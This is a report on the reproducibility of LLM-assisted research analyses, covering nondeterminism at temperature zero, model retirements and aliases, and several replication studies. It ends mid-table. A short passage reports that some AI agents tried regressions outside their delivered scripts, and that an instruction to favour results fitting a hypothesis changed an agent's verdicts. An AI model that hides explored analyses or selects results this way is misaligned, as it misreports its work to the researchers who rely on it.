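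The large commercial providers don't guarantee that the same prompt will give the same output. Anthropic's *Glossary* says that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature zero, both on its own service and through other cloud companies. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says output will be "(mostly) deterministic" if users fix the seed and every other setting. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a fixed seed as a "best effort". Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, says that replies often still vary somewhat when the seed and the system fingerprint both match, and that longer replies tend to vary more. OpenAI may also be dropping the seed. A user on its forum, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, points out that OpenAI has marked it as deprecated in one of its interfaces and left it out of the newer one.

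There are small exceptions. EigenCloud's *EigenAI Overview* describes a service, available on request, that runs only open-source models and returns the same output bit for bit when a user repeats a request with the same settings. The company is interested in verification because, according to *EigenAI* (2026), nobody can check a model's output by running it again if the second run may legitimately differ.

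Suppose an author publishes the prompt behind a script, and a sceptical reader sends it to the same model and gets a different script. On the main commercial services, the reader learns almost nothing from this about whether the author left something out, because an honest author's prompt would often give a different script too. With bit-exact serving, where the same input always gives the same output, a different script would be evidence that the author had left something out.

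### One task, 480 attempts

Those tests measure text or short answers, whereas Cui and Alexander measured what happens to a statistical analysis. Their data come from the Investigative Journalism Foundation, which collects government orders that appoint people to public bodies in Canada. The New Brunswick files cover 2013 to 2024 and hold 3,718 appointments to 43 organizations. They have the inconsistent names, gaps and errors usual in such records, and about 1.5% of the records don't name an organization. The question was how the reappointment rate differs between departments and changes over time.

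They divided the work into five steps.

| Step | What the prompt requested | Where runs differed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combine the 12 yearly files and add a column for the year | Some models left files out or read the years differently |
| 2 | Sort the records and mark a reappointment when the same name, position and organization appear again | Sorting and ties changed which record counted as the first |
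| 3 | Count appointments and reappointments for each organization and year, and compute the rate | Some scripts kept the records with no organization and others lost them |
| 4 | Regress the reappointment rate on the number of appointments | The slopes reflected the earlier differences |
| 5 | Draw a scatter plot with the regression line | Not compared beyond whether an image file existed |

They tested two models each from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6), OpenAI (GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2) and Google (Gemini Flash 3 and Gemini Pro 3). In the single-step version, the model received one prompt describing the whole task and wrote one Python script. In the multi-step version, it received five prompts in turn and wrote a script for each. They ran each combination of model, version and temperature (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) ten times, for a total of 6 × 2 × 4 × 10 = 480 attempts. GPT-5-mini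 doesn't accept a temperature setting, so all 80 of its attempts ran at its default of 1.

The first measure was completion, or whether the code ran and produced the expected files. Single-step prompts usually did better, because one error in the multi-step version stopped every later step. Gemini Flash 3 completed all of its single-step runs and none of its multi-step runs, each of which failed at step 2 because of a wrong file path. GPT-5-mini reached a regression in 33 of its 40 multi-step attempts. Temperature had no consistent relationship with completion.

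Cui and Alexander then compared the output with an analysis by a human, counting only exact matches. Agreement was lowest at steps 2 and 3, where the scripts identify and count reappointments, and tended to be higher for the regression. Where a model's reappointment rates differed from the human's, they were nearly always lower. The wording of step 2 may explain some of this. The instruction was to change the reappointment column to "true" when a combination appeared again, but some people already had "true" on their first appearance in the files. A script that kept those marks would get a higher rate than one that rebuilt the column. Cui and Alexander don't report whether the models' scripts differed in this way.

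A simple automatic check would have caught little of it, because almost every output file had the right columns, the right data types and values in a valid range.

Consistency was measured as the share of the ten runs of each combination that matched the most common output. Even at temperature zero, some runs with the same model and prompt gave different outputs. The regression slopes varied in size and sign and fell into distinct clusters. Such clusters would be expected if a few choices in preparing the data caused most of the variation, with each set of choices leading to its own estimate. The standard errors differed too, which may mean that the scripts kept different numbers of observations.

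Missing organizations can affect the regression even though they occur in only 1.5% of the appointments. The regression uses one row per organization and year, or roughly 200 rows, and a script that treats "no organization" as its own organization can add up to 12 more, one for each year. The prompt didn't say whether to do this, so it can depend on the software's defaults without anyone noticing.

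The effect on the conclusion was much smaller. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is above about 2 or below about −2. Most runs gave t-statistics near zero, as the human analysis did. No multi-step run and only a few single-step runs crossed either threshold. When the t-statistic is close to zero, the data can't distinguish a small positive slope from a small negative one, so a change of sign matters less. The few significant runs are more serious, because an author who ran the prompt only once could have reported a significant result when nearly all the other runs gave none.

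The experiment covers one task and one dataset, and it compares the models with a single human analysis that other analysts might not have matched either. The models also wrote their code without seeing the data and could not read an error message and try again, which is not how people usually work with them. An agent that opened the files might have noticed the missing organizations, though two agents could still have handled them differently. Two of the models ran in unusual conditions, with GPT-5.2's reasoning switched off because it accepts a temperature only that way, and Gemini Pro 3's reasoning kept to a minimum by Cui and Alexander. All three companies have released newer models since.

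Ten runs per combination can also miss rare results. If a model takes some path in 10% of runs, ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and thirty runs will miss it about 4% of the time.

### How small disagreements add up

A real analysis contains many choices, and nearly perfect agreement on each can still leave two analyses different. Suppose a script involves ten choices that could each go more than one way, and that two runs of the same prompt agree on any one of them with probability 0.95. If the choices are independent, the probability that they agree on all ten is

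0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If two runs of the same prompt agree on each choice in an analysis with probability 0.95, independently of the other choices, the probability that they agree on every choice is about 0.60 with ten choices and 0.36 with twenty. The 0.95 is an invented figure, but it describes a fairly steady model. When each choice has two options, the model has to pick its usual one about 97% of the time for two runs to agree that often. For two runs to agree on all ten choices with probability 0.95, they would have to agree on each with probability 0.995.

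In practice the choices aren't independent. A script that removes everyone with any missing value handles missing income, age and working hours with a single choice, which makes complete agreement more likely than the formula predicts. The formula gives the chance that two runs make all the same choices. Some choices don't affect the estimate, so the chance that two runs reach the same number is usually higher.

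One wide-open choice lowers the chance of complete agreement more than several nearly settled ones. If two runs agree on each of nine choices with probability 0.95, and the tenth is the missing-income line, on which they agree at most 46% of the time, the chance that they agree on all ten drops to at most about 0.29. Adding "drop anyone with no income figure" to the prompt would raise it to about 0.63, if the model always obeyed. A researcher who wants a prompt that others can reuse therefore gains most by finding the few choices that are still open. These are hard to identify in advance, so the researcher may have to compare several runs to find them.

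### Repeating a choice does not justify it

Suppose a provider did offer perfectly repeatable output, and the researcher sent the survey prompt ten times at temperature zero. All ten scripts would drop the 120 people. Because these would be repeats of the same run, the researcher could not tell from their agreement whether dropping those people was right, or whether the model was almost as likely to choose the alternative.

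Fixing a seed at a higher temperature has the same limitation. Statisticians who run simulations routinely publish the seed so that others can get the same figures, but they also check that the conclusion doesn't depend on the seed. Publishing a seed with a prompt doesn't replace that check.

Two runs can differ in wording and still agree on everything that matters. If one run's answer is that Feynman was born in Queens and another's is that he was born in New York City, both are true, because Queens is in New York City. Similarly, two scripts can use different variable names and comments and still compute the same slope. They would fail a word-for-word comparison but pass a comparison of estimates.

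Exact repetition would still let a reader confirm that a published prompt produced the published script, and let a programmer find an error that appears only occasionally. But researchers can already reproduce the published number more easily by saving the script and running it again.

### Experiments that would settle it

Cui and Alexander would like to see tests with more specific prompts, other kinds of data, and agents that can inspect intermediate results and correct their mistakes. The most informative study would combine all three. Researchers would take perhaps thirty datasets from different fields and write three prompts for each, from a one-line question to a full specification. They would then run an agent at least thirty times on every prompt and record the choices in each script as well as the final estimate. Some of the datasets should be simulated, so that researchers know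 the true answer and can tell a defensible difference from a mistake.

Researchers could separate the causes of variation by running open-weight models on a deterministic server. At temperature zero the server would always return the same script, so if they raised the temperature and changed only the seed, any variation would come from sampling. If they then fixed the seed and switched to ordinary batching, the remaining differences would come from rounding.

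If agents given a full specification reached the same estimate in nearly every run, a published prompt would be almost as useful to a second researcher as code. If their estimates still fell into clusters, the prompt would document the question and the instructions but would not determine the estimate. Authors would then need to publish the script they used and report how far the estimates from other runs differed from its result.

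## What happens when the model is updated or withdrawn

Many commercial models go offline within two years, and most readers then can't run a published prompt on them. Cui and Alexander used six models for their 480 attempts. OpenAI lists 11 December 2026 as the retirement date for one of them, GPT-5-mini. Google already lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview, probably the model Cui and Alexander call Gemini Pro 3, as shut down.

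Withdrawing a model interferes much more with regenerating code from a prompt than with re-running existing code. A Python script that GPT-5-mini wrote in the spring will still run in January, unless it calls the model.

### What a model name pins down

Some model names are aliases, which can point to a different snapshot from one day to the next. Google offers aliases ending in "latest" and switches them with each new release, after two weeks' notice by email. The alias gemini-flash-latest moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, according to a copy of Google's changelog kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026). If the researcher with the home-working survey had sent 400 written answers to that alias on 18 May and the other 240 on 20 May, two different models would have labelled them, but only the alias would appear in the script.

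Readers can't always recognize a snapshot by its name. Before its 4.6 generation of models, Anthropic put a date in each snapshot's name and used shorter, undated names as aliases. Starting with that generation, the undated name identifies the snapshot itself. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that these names move to the newest version. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one name for that model, with no date.

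| Name in a methods section | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | A snapshot |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | An alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | A snapshot, although it has no date |
| gpt-6-astra | The only snapshot that OpenAI lists for the model |
| gemini-3.5-flash | A "stable" model, which Google says usually doesn't change |
| gemini-flash-latest | An alias that Google moves with each release |

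Snapshots from the same model family can give different results, according to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, and OpenAI recommends that developers name a specific one. An author who used an alias can still help readers by reporting the date of access, which is an item on the GUIDE-LLM checklist. Readers can then look up which snapshot the alias pointed to on that day, if someone kept a record.

### What can change behind a fixed name

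Anthropic promises not to alter the weights or configuration behind a snapshot's name, but it does change the systems around the model. These include the router that passes each request to a server, the safety classifiers that look for harmful content, and the code that draws each next word. Anthropic says that updates to these systems occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior" and are the most likely explanation when a stable model starts to behave differently.

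Even a minor change can affect a dataset. Suppose one of the 640 people who wrote in the survey's comment box mentioned suicidal thoughts. A stricter classifier might block a request to label that comment, even though the same request went through a year earlier, and the new dataset would then be missing a label that the original had.

Chat products add a system prompt, which the provider can change without changing the model's name. Researchers who call the model from a program have more control, because they can write and publish their own system prompt.

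An API update can also remove settings that an analysis relies on. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its API dated 21 October 2026 removed temperature and two related settings, so requests that include them fail. A script that sets the temperature to zero for Claude Opus 4.6 works under an older version of the API but not under the new one, even though the model is the same. Authors should therefore report the API version along with the model.

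OpenAI's system fingerprint lets users detect some of these changes. A researcher who saves the fingerprint with every reply can see whether the configuration changed partway through the 640 labels, and can then relabel a sample to check whether the change affected the labels. However, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes the fingerprint as an optional field, so some replies may lack one, and researchers can't use it to restore the old configuration.

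Even the prompt can be lost if only the provider stores it. OpenAI used to let customers save prompts on its servers and call them from a program by reference. It set 30 November 2026 as the end date for this service and told customers to move the prompts into their own code. If a replication package contains only the reference, other researchers cannot read the prompt.

### How long a snapshot lasts

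Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in its name, 5 August 2025. By the same measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months and Claude Haiku 3 lasted 25. OpenAI will shut down the first GPT-5 snapshot after 16 months and the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o after 29.

Academic publishing can easily take longer than that. Suppose the researcher used Claude Opus 4.1 to label the survey answers in September 2025 and submitted the article in January 2026. If a referee asked in September 2026 how the labels would change with a clearer instruction, the researcher couldn't find out, because requests to that model now return an error. The researcher would still have the stored labels and any script the model had written.

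Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three for specialized variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It may give shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half the minimum it promises for generally available models. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions customers have fine-tuned on their own examples, so a researcher who trained one on hand-labelled survey answers would lose it too.

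A model may still be available elsewhere after its developer retires it. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude models on their own cloud platforms and set their own retirement dates. OpenAI may sell customers dedicated computers to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but they have to ask its sales team. A large company might do this to protect a product, but a graduate student checking a paper probably wouldn't.

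In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. This would let Anthropic bring a model back, but researchers have no right to use the stored weights, and the promise doesn't cover the software around them. OpenAI's list of retirements contains no similar promise.

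Anthropic has so far made one notable exception to its retirements. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat product, and to API users who ask. It intends to grant those requests "liberally", according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It hasn't promised to do the same for other models, explaining that the cost of keeping models online rises roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because users were fond of it, so researchers may be unable to rerun analyses that used a less popular model.

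### How much an update changes the answers

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou sent the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got better at it. The June models also made more formatting mistakes in code, so their programs often wouldn't run without being corrected.

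This study compared two dated versions, so it measured the effect of an update. It didn't test whether one snapshot changes over its lifetime, though people often cite it as evidence that models drift, meaning that they change while their names stay the same. Baltes and colleagues warn of such changes, while OpenAI has said that it doesn't make changes that affect a pinned model's output. Angermeir and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement and say that nobody has clearly shown how far it holds in practice.

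### Five studies that would run

Angermeir and colleagues tested how updates, withdrawals and neglect had affected a set of papers. They collected 85 papers with experiments on language models from two software-engineering conferences held in 2024. They picked the seven from the smaller conference because each had an ACM badge, which they took as a sign of good supporting material.

The papers reported their prompts more often than most other details. Fifty of the 85 gave the prompts, in full or as templates. Only 29 gave the temperature, 22 explained how they dealt with the limit on how much text the model can take in, and 14 reported the other settings that control random sampling. Eight identified the model only by a general term like "ChatGPT" or "LLM".

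Thirty-five papers came without code or data, and another 15 came with files too incomplete to repair. Among the 69 papers that used OpenAI's models, 18 had material that looked usable, but only five of those could be made to run.

Angermeir and colleagues put each of the five studies into a software container, a package that fixes the versions of the programs a study needs. They repaired faults where they could without altering the experiment, and they didn't ask the original authors for help. They ran each study up to 30 times, stopping early if the cost reached $500. From these runs they estimated the range that should contain 95% of results, and judged a published figure reproducible if it fell inside that range.

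| What the model did | Result of the repeated runs | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Translated programs into other languages | Both published success rates far above the range | Not reproduced |
| Wrote summaries of code | No published score inside the range | Not reproduced |
| Wrote regular expressions (patterns for searching text) | 5 of 26 published figures inside the range | Not reproduced |
| Looked for security flaws in code | About two thirds of the figures inside the range | Partly reproduced |
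| Sorted the entries in computer logs | 25 of 32 figures inside the range and the rest close | Partly reproduced |

The translation study had the largest gap. Pan and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 successfully translated 79.9% of Python programs and 85.5% of Go programs. In 15 repetitions, Angermeir and colleagues got roughly 46 to 55% for Python and 50 to 55% for Go. Their best single run reached 56%, so random variation between runs can't explain the gap.

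Pan and colleagues didn't say which version of GPT-4 they used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose the snapshot gpt-4-0613. The model version might explain why the two studies' results differed. But Angermeir and colleagues also had to build the software that runs the translated programs, because the original package didn't include it, and a difference in that software could change how many translations count as successful.

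The original study of code summaries found that adding information about each piece of code to the prompt improved the summaries. When Angermeir and colleagues repeated the experiment, the added information still helped a little for Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP. They suspect that they were using a newer version of GPT-3.5, which needed different prompting. If so, the published prompt recorded what the original researchers had done, but the study's advice about how to write prompts had gone out of date when the model changed.

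The two partial successes are less reassuring than they look. In the study of security flaws, the precision of one configuration (the share of its warnings that were correct) varied from 50% to 82% over 30 identical runs, so almost any plausible figure would have fallen inside that range. In the study of computer logs, most scores were so close to perfect that they had little room to vary.

### What the failures can't tell apart

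Angermeir and colleagues counted the faults in the 18 studies that had looked usable, many of which had more than one. Six studies were missing files, six had problems with library versions, five had errors in their code, and five used models that OpenAI had since withdrawn. This supports Vilhuber's emphasis on ordinary failures, since authors could have prevented most of these faults without thinking about language models.

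Angermeir and colleagues' attempts to reproduce five studies can't show how much the models themselves had changed. If a result differs, the cause might be another snapshot, a replacement library, or evaluation code that they had to reconstruct. In the study of regular expressions, the paper named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 but the published code didn't, and Angermeir and colleagues ran a later one. Their record of the versions is also inconsistent. They write that the code-summary paper didn't state a version, but a table in their own article marks the version as set. They wanted to test OpenAI's statement about pinned models but couldn't, because too few studies had pinned one.

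A program can't call a model without sending it a prompt, so the prompts or the code that builds them must have been available for the five studies that ran. That wasn't enough to recover the published figures. But Angermeir and colleagues didn't compare papers that published prompts with papers that didn't, so we can't tell from their work how much prompts help when everything else is in order.

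Quality labels were also an unreliable guide to which packages were sound. Half of the papers with the ACM's badge for reusable material did not meet its requirements about a year after receiving it, and may never have met them.

### Storing the model yourself

Open-weight models solve the problem of withdrawal, because a provider can't delete a file from someone else's disk. A researcher who wants others to run the same model years later has to keep four things:

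- The weights, in the exact compressed form used in the study.
- A checksum, so that readers can confirm that their file is identical.
- The program that ran the model and the libraries it depends on, ideally in a container like those that Angermeir and colleagues built.
- The configuration, which includes the settings, the system prompt, the longest text the model may take in, and the template that joins the system prompt and the user's message into a single input.

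With all four, a reader can run the same model on the same inputs. The replies may still differ slightly on another graphics card because of rounding. The container will eventually stop working, when new chips no longer support the old software. A reader could then load the same weights into a newer program, which users of a withdrawn commercial model cannot do.

Many researchers can't run a large model, so they rent one from a company that hosts open weights. Two hosts can offer a model under the same name but with different compression, templates and length limits. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory but changes the numbers the model computes with. In the invented survey script, the original model might drop the 120 people without an income figure with probability 60%, while a compressed copy might do so with probability 40% and be more likely to fill in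 the missing figures. At temperature zero, the two hosts would always return different analyses.

Much like an alias, the name of an open model on a hosted service doesn't fully identify what was run, so authors also need to report the host, the date and the level of compression. The advantage of an open model is that a reader who gets a different result can download the weights and check, whereas with a closed model the reader has to take the company's word.

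The main drawbacks are hardware and quality. Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman test, has about 235 billion weights. At two bytes each, a common format, they take up 470 gigabytes, so just holding them requires six graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Compressed to half a byte each, they need about 118 gigabytes and fit on two cards. The smaller Qwen3-8B needs about 16 gigabytes and can run on a good desktop computer, but a smaller model will usually make more mistakes. If it mislabels 60 of the 640 survey answers, anyone can reproduce its labels, but those 60 will still be wrong.

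Half of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined lacked the comparison with an open model that Baltes and colleagues recommend. Angermeir and colleagues didn't investigate whether such comparisons make results easier to reproduce. A comparison is most useful if both models' labels lead to the same estimate, because readers can then check the conclusion with the open model after the commercial one is withdrawn. If only the commercial model's labels show that people who work from home are more satisfied, readers can reproduce the open model's result but not the one the paper relied on.

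### Separating drift from broken code

To measure drift, someone could send a few hundred fixed prompts to each major snapshot several times a week, from its release to its retirement, and save the replies and fingerprints. An open-weight model on a server that nobody updates would serve as the control. If replies from different months differ no more than replies from the same afternoon, authors can treat a snapshot as fixed until its retirement. If they differ more, readers would also need the date of every request, and they could learn little about the original study from a single re-run.

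Researchers can only separate the effects of model changes from those of broken code if they have complete packages and a snapshot that is still running. A team could take twenty recent papers that name their snapshot and rerun each analysis in four ways, pairing the original or a newer snapshot with the original or a rebuilt software environment. For the translation study, this would have shown whether the gap of roughly 30 percentage points came from GPT-4 or from the software that ran the programs. The work has to start soon after publication because some snapshots are available for only a year.

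Using open-weight models as a remedy still needs to be tested. Researchers could give the same analysis prompt and dataset to one open model on five hosting services and on a local copy with a published checksum, with thirty runs on each. If estimates from the same host vary as much as estimates from different hosts, naming the model is enough. If one host's estimates consistently differ from the rest, researchers who use a hosted open model will also have to publish its configuration, or run the model themselves.

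## What prompts add when code and data are published

If a model was used only to write the script, a second researcher can rerun the script without the model or its prompt. Publishing the prompt with working code can therefore only help with something other than rerunning the analysis.

### How often published code still works

Published code doesn't always run, and when it runs it doesn't always give the published result. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) searched for the data and code of a random sample of 600 papers, published in 62 journals from 2009 to 2018. They obtained both for 20% of the papers and neither for 72%. Analysts then tried to reproduce the results of 145 papers from whatever material was available. They called a reproduction precise if every statistic they checked matched the published value,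 and approximate if every statistic was within 15% of it (within 0.05 for p-values).

| Material the analysts had | Precise | Precise or approximate |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 75% | 88% |
| The authors' data only | 43% | 73% |
| Only the sources from which to rebuild the data | 11% | 38% |

When they had the code and data, the analysts had to do little more than run the code for 63% of the papers. This figure comes from the accepted manuscript, and the overall rates in the published abstract are about a point higher. The papers are too old for language models to have written their code, so they can't show whether a model's scripts last better or worse than a person's.

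The usual causes of failure are mundane, and a prompt wouldn't fix them. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) lists scripts that need Stata (a commercial statistics program) on a computer without it, file paths that exist only on the author's machine, libraries that a script uses but never loads, and commands that work only in one editor.

A ready-made software environment can fix some of these failures. In *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), attempts to reuse shared methods from computational social science succeeded 72% of the time from ordinary repositories and 90% of the time in a preset online environment, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) reports that rebuilt environments got 71.5% of scholarly notebooks running when no list of required software was available, but the results often differed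 from the originals.

Code helps even people who can't run it, because it fully describes the calculation. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents translated packages written mostly in Stata into Python or R and matched the published coefficients almost exactly.

### Human teams with and without the code

The figures from Miske and colleagues can't isolate the effect of having the code, because researchers who share code may also keep better records. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, avoided this problem by assigning the materials at random. They asked 85 teams to reproduce a 2014 article by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan on whether immigration weakens public support for social policy. They gave 39 teams the article and its Stata code. The other 46 received a description of the methods and the direction and significance of each result, but not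 the numbers or the code.

Most teams in both groups reached the same broad findings. With the code, 95.7% of estimates had the same sign as the original and fell on the same side of the 5% significance threshold, compared with 89.3% without it. The groups differed more in how closely they matched the original numbers. With the code, 76.9% of estimates came within 1% of the original, and 48.1% did without it. Of the 39 teams with the code, 24 got nearly all their estimates that close, compared with three of the 46 teams without it.

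Where details were missing, teams without the code followed their own habits. Brady and Finnigan had counted people who help a family member with work as part-time workers, but some teams put them outside the labour force and others counted them as unemployed. Some teams removed everyone with any missing answer at the start, and others removed people separately for each regression. Results could also differ in the last decimal place between Stata and R, because Stata always rounds a final 5 up and R sometimes rounds it down.

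### One article at five levels of disclosure

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same article to test AI agents at five levels of information instead of two. They asked Claude Code (running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running OpenAI's GPT-5.5) to reproduce 72 coefficients from two of its tables. Each level added something:

1. The research question, with notes on how to build the variables.
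2. A description of the statistical model.
3. The published results.
4. The authors' Stata code.
5. The complete package, including the full article and access to the web.

A coefficient counted as an exact match only if its odds ratio, z-score and significance stars all agreed with the article, to three decimal places for the two numbers. The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of supporting a policy change when immigration rises by one unit, and the z-score is the estimate divided by its standard error.

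With the code, the agents matched every coefficient except one, which the article had printed with the wrong number of stars. Without the code, Claude Code matched less than 1% on average at every level. Codex matched 1.1% when it had only the methods text and 39.4% when it also had the published results.

The 39.4% figure averages very different runs. In two of five Codex runs, at least 95.8% of the odds ratios and z-scores were right, and in two others almost none were. Elsewhere the paper gives ten runs per level, so it is unclear how many runs the average includes. Alizadeh and colleagues think the successful runs happened to match Stata's estimation routine and rounding, while others used a Python routine that gave a different third decimal. An agent with the published table can also check whether it has found the right method, but Claude Code had the same table and had almost no success.

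The agents recovered the sign and significance of coefficients much more often than their exact values. With the least information, Claude Code got both sign and significance right for 68.6% of coefficients and Codex for 77.8%. Once they had the regression specification, these rates rose to 92.5% and 97.8%. A good description of the model could be enough for a reader to check whether the article's conclusion follows from its data, but finding out why one coefficient is 1.128 requires the code.

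Alizadeh and colleagues traced most of the misses they inspected to four choices that neither the article nor its supplement mentions:

- How to treat 999,996, the number that the 1996 survey file uses for people who gave no household income.
- What to enter for self-employment when someone was outside the labour force.
- How to sort the education codes, which differ between the 1996 and 2006 surveys, into the article's three categories.
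- Which country to leave out as the baseline when the regression adjusts for differences between countries.

The runs made these choices differently, and the number of respondents varied by up to about 1,000 for each outcome. Using a different baseline country should not normally change the other coefficients, so the choices about income, employment and education probably caused most of the variation in the results. For example, if the home-working survey stored a blank income as 999,996 and a script treated that as an actual income, the 120 people who didn't answer would appear to be the richest in the sample, and the script would run without an error.

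The experiment covers only one article. It is well known, so its code may have been in the models' training data, even though the models had no web access at the first four levels. The notes also gave the agents column names, code lists and a one-year lag that aren't in the article, so agents working from the article alone would probably have done worse.

### When more description makes no difference

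*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* covers many more studies, and its results for methods sections are less encouraging. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues took 180 published studies from psychology, economics and political science and wrote a short plain-language claim for each. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the claim, the data and some or all of the paper, but never the original code, and had it write and run its own analysis five times. They converted the results to Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so that they could compare them across studies. The model produced no usable estimate for 11 studies. The table shows how often its average estimate was close to the published one in the other 169.

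| What the model could read | Within 0.05 | Within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| The full paper | 24% | 50% |
| The paper without its methods section | 24% | 52% |
| The abstract only | 22% | 46% |

The differences between the rows are no larger than chance would produce. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the claim and the layout of the data guide the model, and that once it has found one plausible way to connect them, more detail about the original method changes little.

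This seems to conflict with the immigration article, where a description of the regression helped a lot. The instructions probably explain the difference. Alizadeh and colleagues asked for 72 specific numbers, so the agents had a strong reason to follow the description. Holtdirk and colleagues asked the model to commit to "one reasonable analysis" of the claim, which it could do while ignoring the methods section. A description narrows the results only if the analyst treats it as binding, and this is presumably also true of a published prompt.

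The 24% also understates what a model can do with the right data. For some studies, Holtdirk and colleagues had only data from a later replication, and nobody could expect those data to reproduce the original number. The rate rose to 40% in a subset of 82 studies, for most of which the original data were available. Human analysts who had reanalysed the same studies, also with the full paper, came within 0.05 in 28% of cases. At the looser standard of 0.20, the rates were 65% for the model and 66% for the humans. The model reached the original conclusion in 95% of these studies and the humans in 83%.

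The comparison doesn't show that the model was the better analyst, because the human analysts could choose their own specifications and many may have had good reasons to depart from the original. But even experts who had the complete article usually got a different number.

Bertran and colleagues had a better result when they gave AI analysts the specification of one human team, Pope and Pope, from the soccer study. The 29 teams in that study examined whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. The AI analysts could depart from the specification where they thought they should, but their estimates still clustered around Pope and Pope's own, and the choices the team had left undocumented didn't change the conclusion.

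So a written specification can sometimes be precise enough to lead independent analysts to nearly the same result. This may have been an easy case, because Bertran and colleagues warn that models are likely to have seen the soccer dataset's findings in training. They also tested only one of the 29 specifications. Still, an author could easily run the test before submitting a paper.

### Choices that the written report leaves out

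Authors can only publish a complete specification if they know which choices they made. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) measured how many of the choices made in the code are missing from the report. They used 204 of Bertran and colleagues' AI analyses of the soccer data and the scripts of 19 human teams. Language models separated the lines of each script that carry out an analytic decision from those that do something else, such as load a file or draw a chart. The models then looked for sentences in the written report that describe each decision.

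A reader with only the report could recover about 64% of the coded decisions in the AI analyses and about 53% in the human ones. When a report mentioned a decision, its description matched the code 92% of the time for AI analysts and 85% for humans. Balaji and colleagues count between 7 and 9% of decisions as silent, meaning the report leaves them out altogether. Each script contains about 18 decisions, so that would be one or two per analysis.

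The share of decisions that a paper never mentions is much smaller than the share a reader can't recover, probably because many sentences mention a decision without giving its details. For example, "We adjusted for income" refers to the line of the survey script that drops 120 people, but a reader couldn't tell from that sentence that those people are missing.

The 7 to 9% rate is uncertain. When Balaji and colleagues gave the reading task to a different Claude model, the rate roughly doubled, and they haven't established which model's reading is more accurate. The human figures are also uncertain, because they come from only 19 scripts.

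Of the choices in these scripts, how analysts estimated standard errors had the strongest association with whether they found the hypothesis supported. How they treated missing skin-tone ratings had one of the next strongest. Balaji and colleagues don't report how often these choices were silent, and the associations don't prove that the choices caused the conclusions.

Every version of Bertran and colleagues' prompt told the AI analysts to document their methodological choices. Someone who read only the prompt would therefore expect complete reports, and nobody could spot the gaps by reading a report alone. Only the script has to include the choices behind the final estimate, because the computer couldn't carry them out otherwise.

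A reporting checklist can't fully replace the script. Bertran and colleagues listed decision types in advance, but a third of the 1,120 choices they extracted from the soccer analyses fit none of them. Authors who fill in a form about outliers, covariates and standard errors will miss any choice the form doesn't cover.

Even the script can be an incomplete record of the work. Balaji and colleagues found signs that some agents had searched through specifications outside the code they delivered. If an agent tries twelve regressions in its Python session and saves only one, the script will run without errors but omit the other eleven.

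### What readers can learn from a prompt

The script shows what the computer did, but often not what the researcher meant it to do. Breznau and colleagues ran into this problem when they examined their teams' code. They corrected obvious mistakes, such as a copied block where someone forgot to change the variable name, only where they could tell what the team would otherwise have done. They could tell in 14 instances, and left many more mistakes alone. In another 22 instances, they couldn't decide whether they were looking at a mistake or a team's normal way of working. One team used Australia as its baseline country instead of the United States. Breznau and colleagues didn't treat this as a mistake, because the team had left a note explaining that its instructions named no baseline.

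A prompt can serve as such a note. Suppose the researcher in the home-working survey wrote "fill in missing incomes with the average for the person's age group" and the script drops the 120 people instead. Dropping them is an ordinary way of handling missing data, so a reader would need the prompt as well as the script to see that the script is wrong.

The prompt can also show who made a choice. If the researcher asked the model to drop people with no income figure, someone presumably considered it. If the researcher wrote only "clean the file" and the model dropped them, perhaps nobody weighed the alternatives. A referee with limited time would do well to start with the choices the prompt left to the model.

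The researcher's instructions also matter. Alizadeh and colleagues also had agents design their own analyses, and an instruction to select results that fit the hypothesis changed most of one agent's verdicts but barely changed its estimates. As Bertran and colleagues argue, readers can't see such an instruction in the script.

Prompts are a less reliable source of reasons for the decisions in an analysis. Scientists seem to want these reasons, and they rarely find them in code. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) cites a case study of three large research software projects, in which the documentation explained how the code implemented formulas, but the scientists who used it needed to know why the researchers had made certain decisions. A prompt helps if it includes the reason, as in "drop them, because people skipped the income question when the form failed to load".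 Many prompts give only the command.

| Question about the survey | Script | Prompt | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
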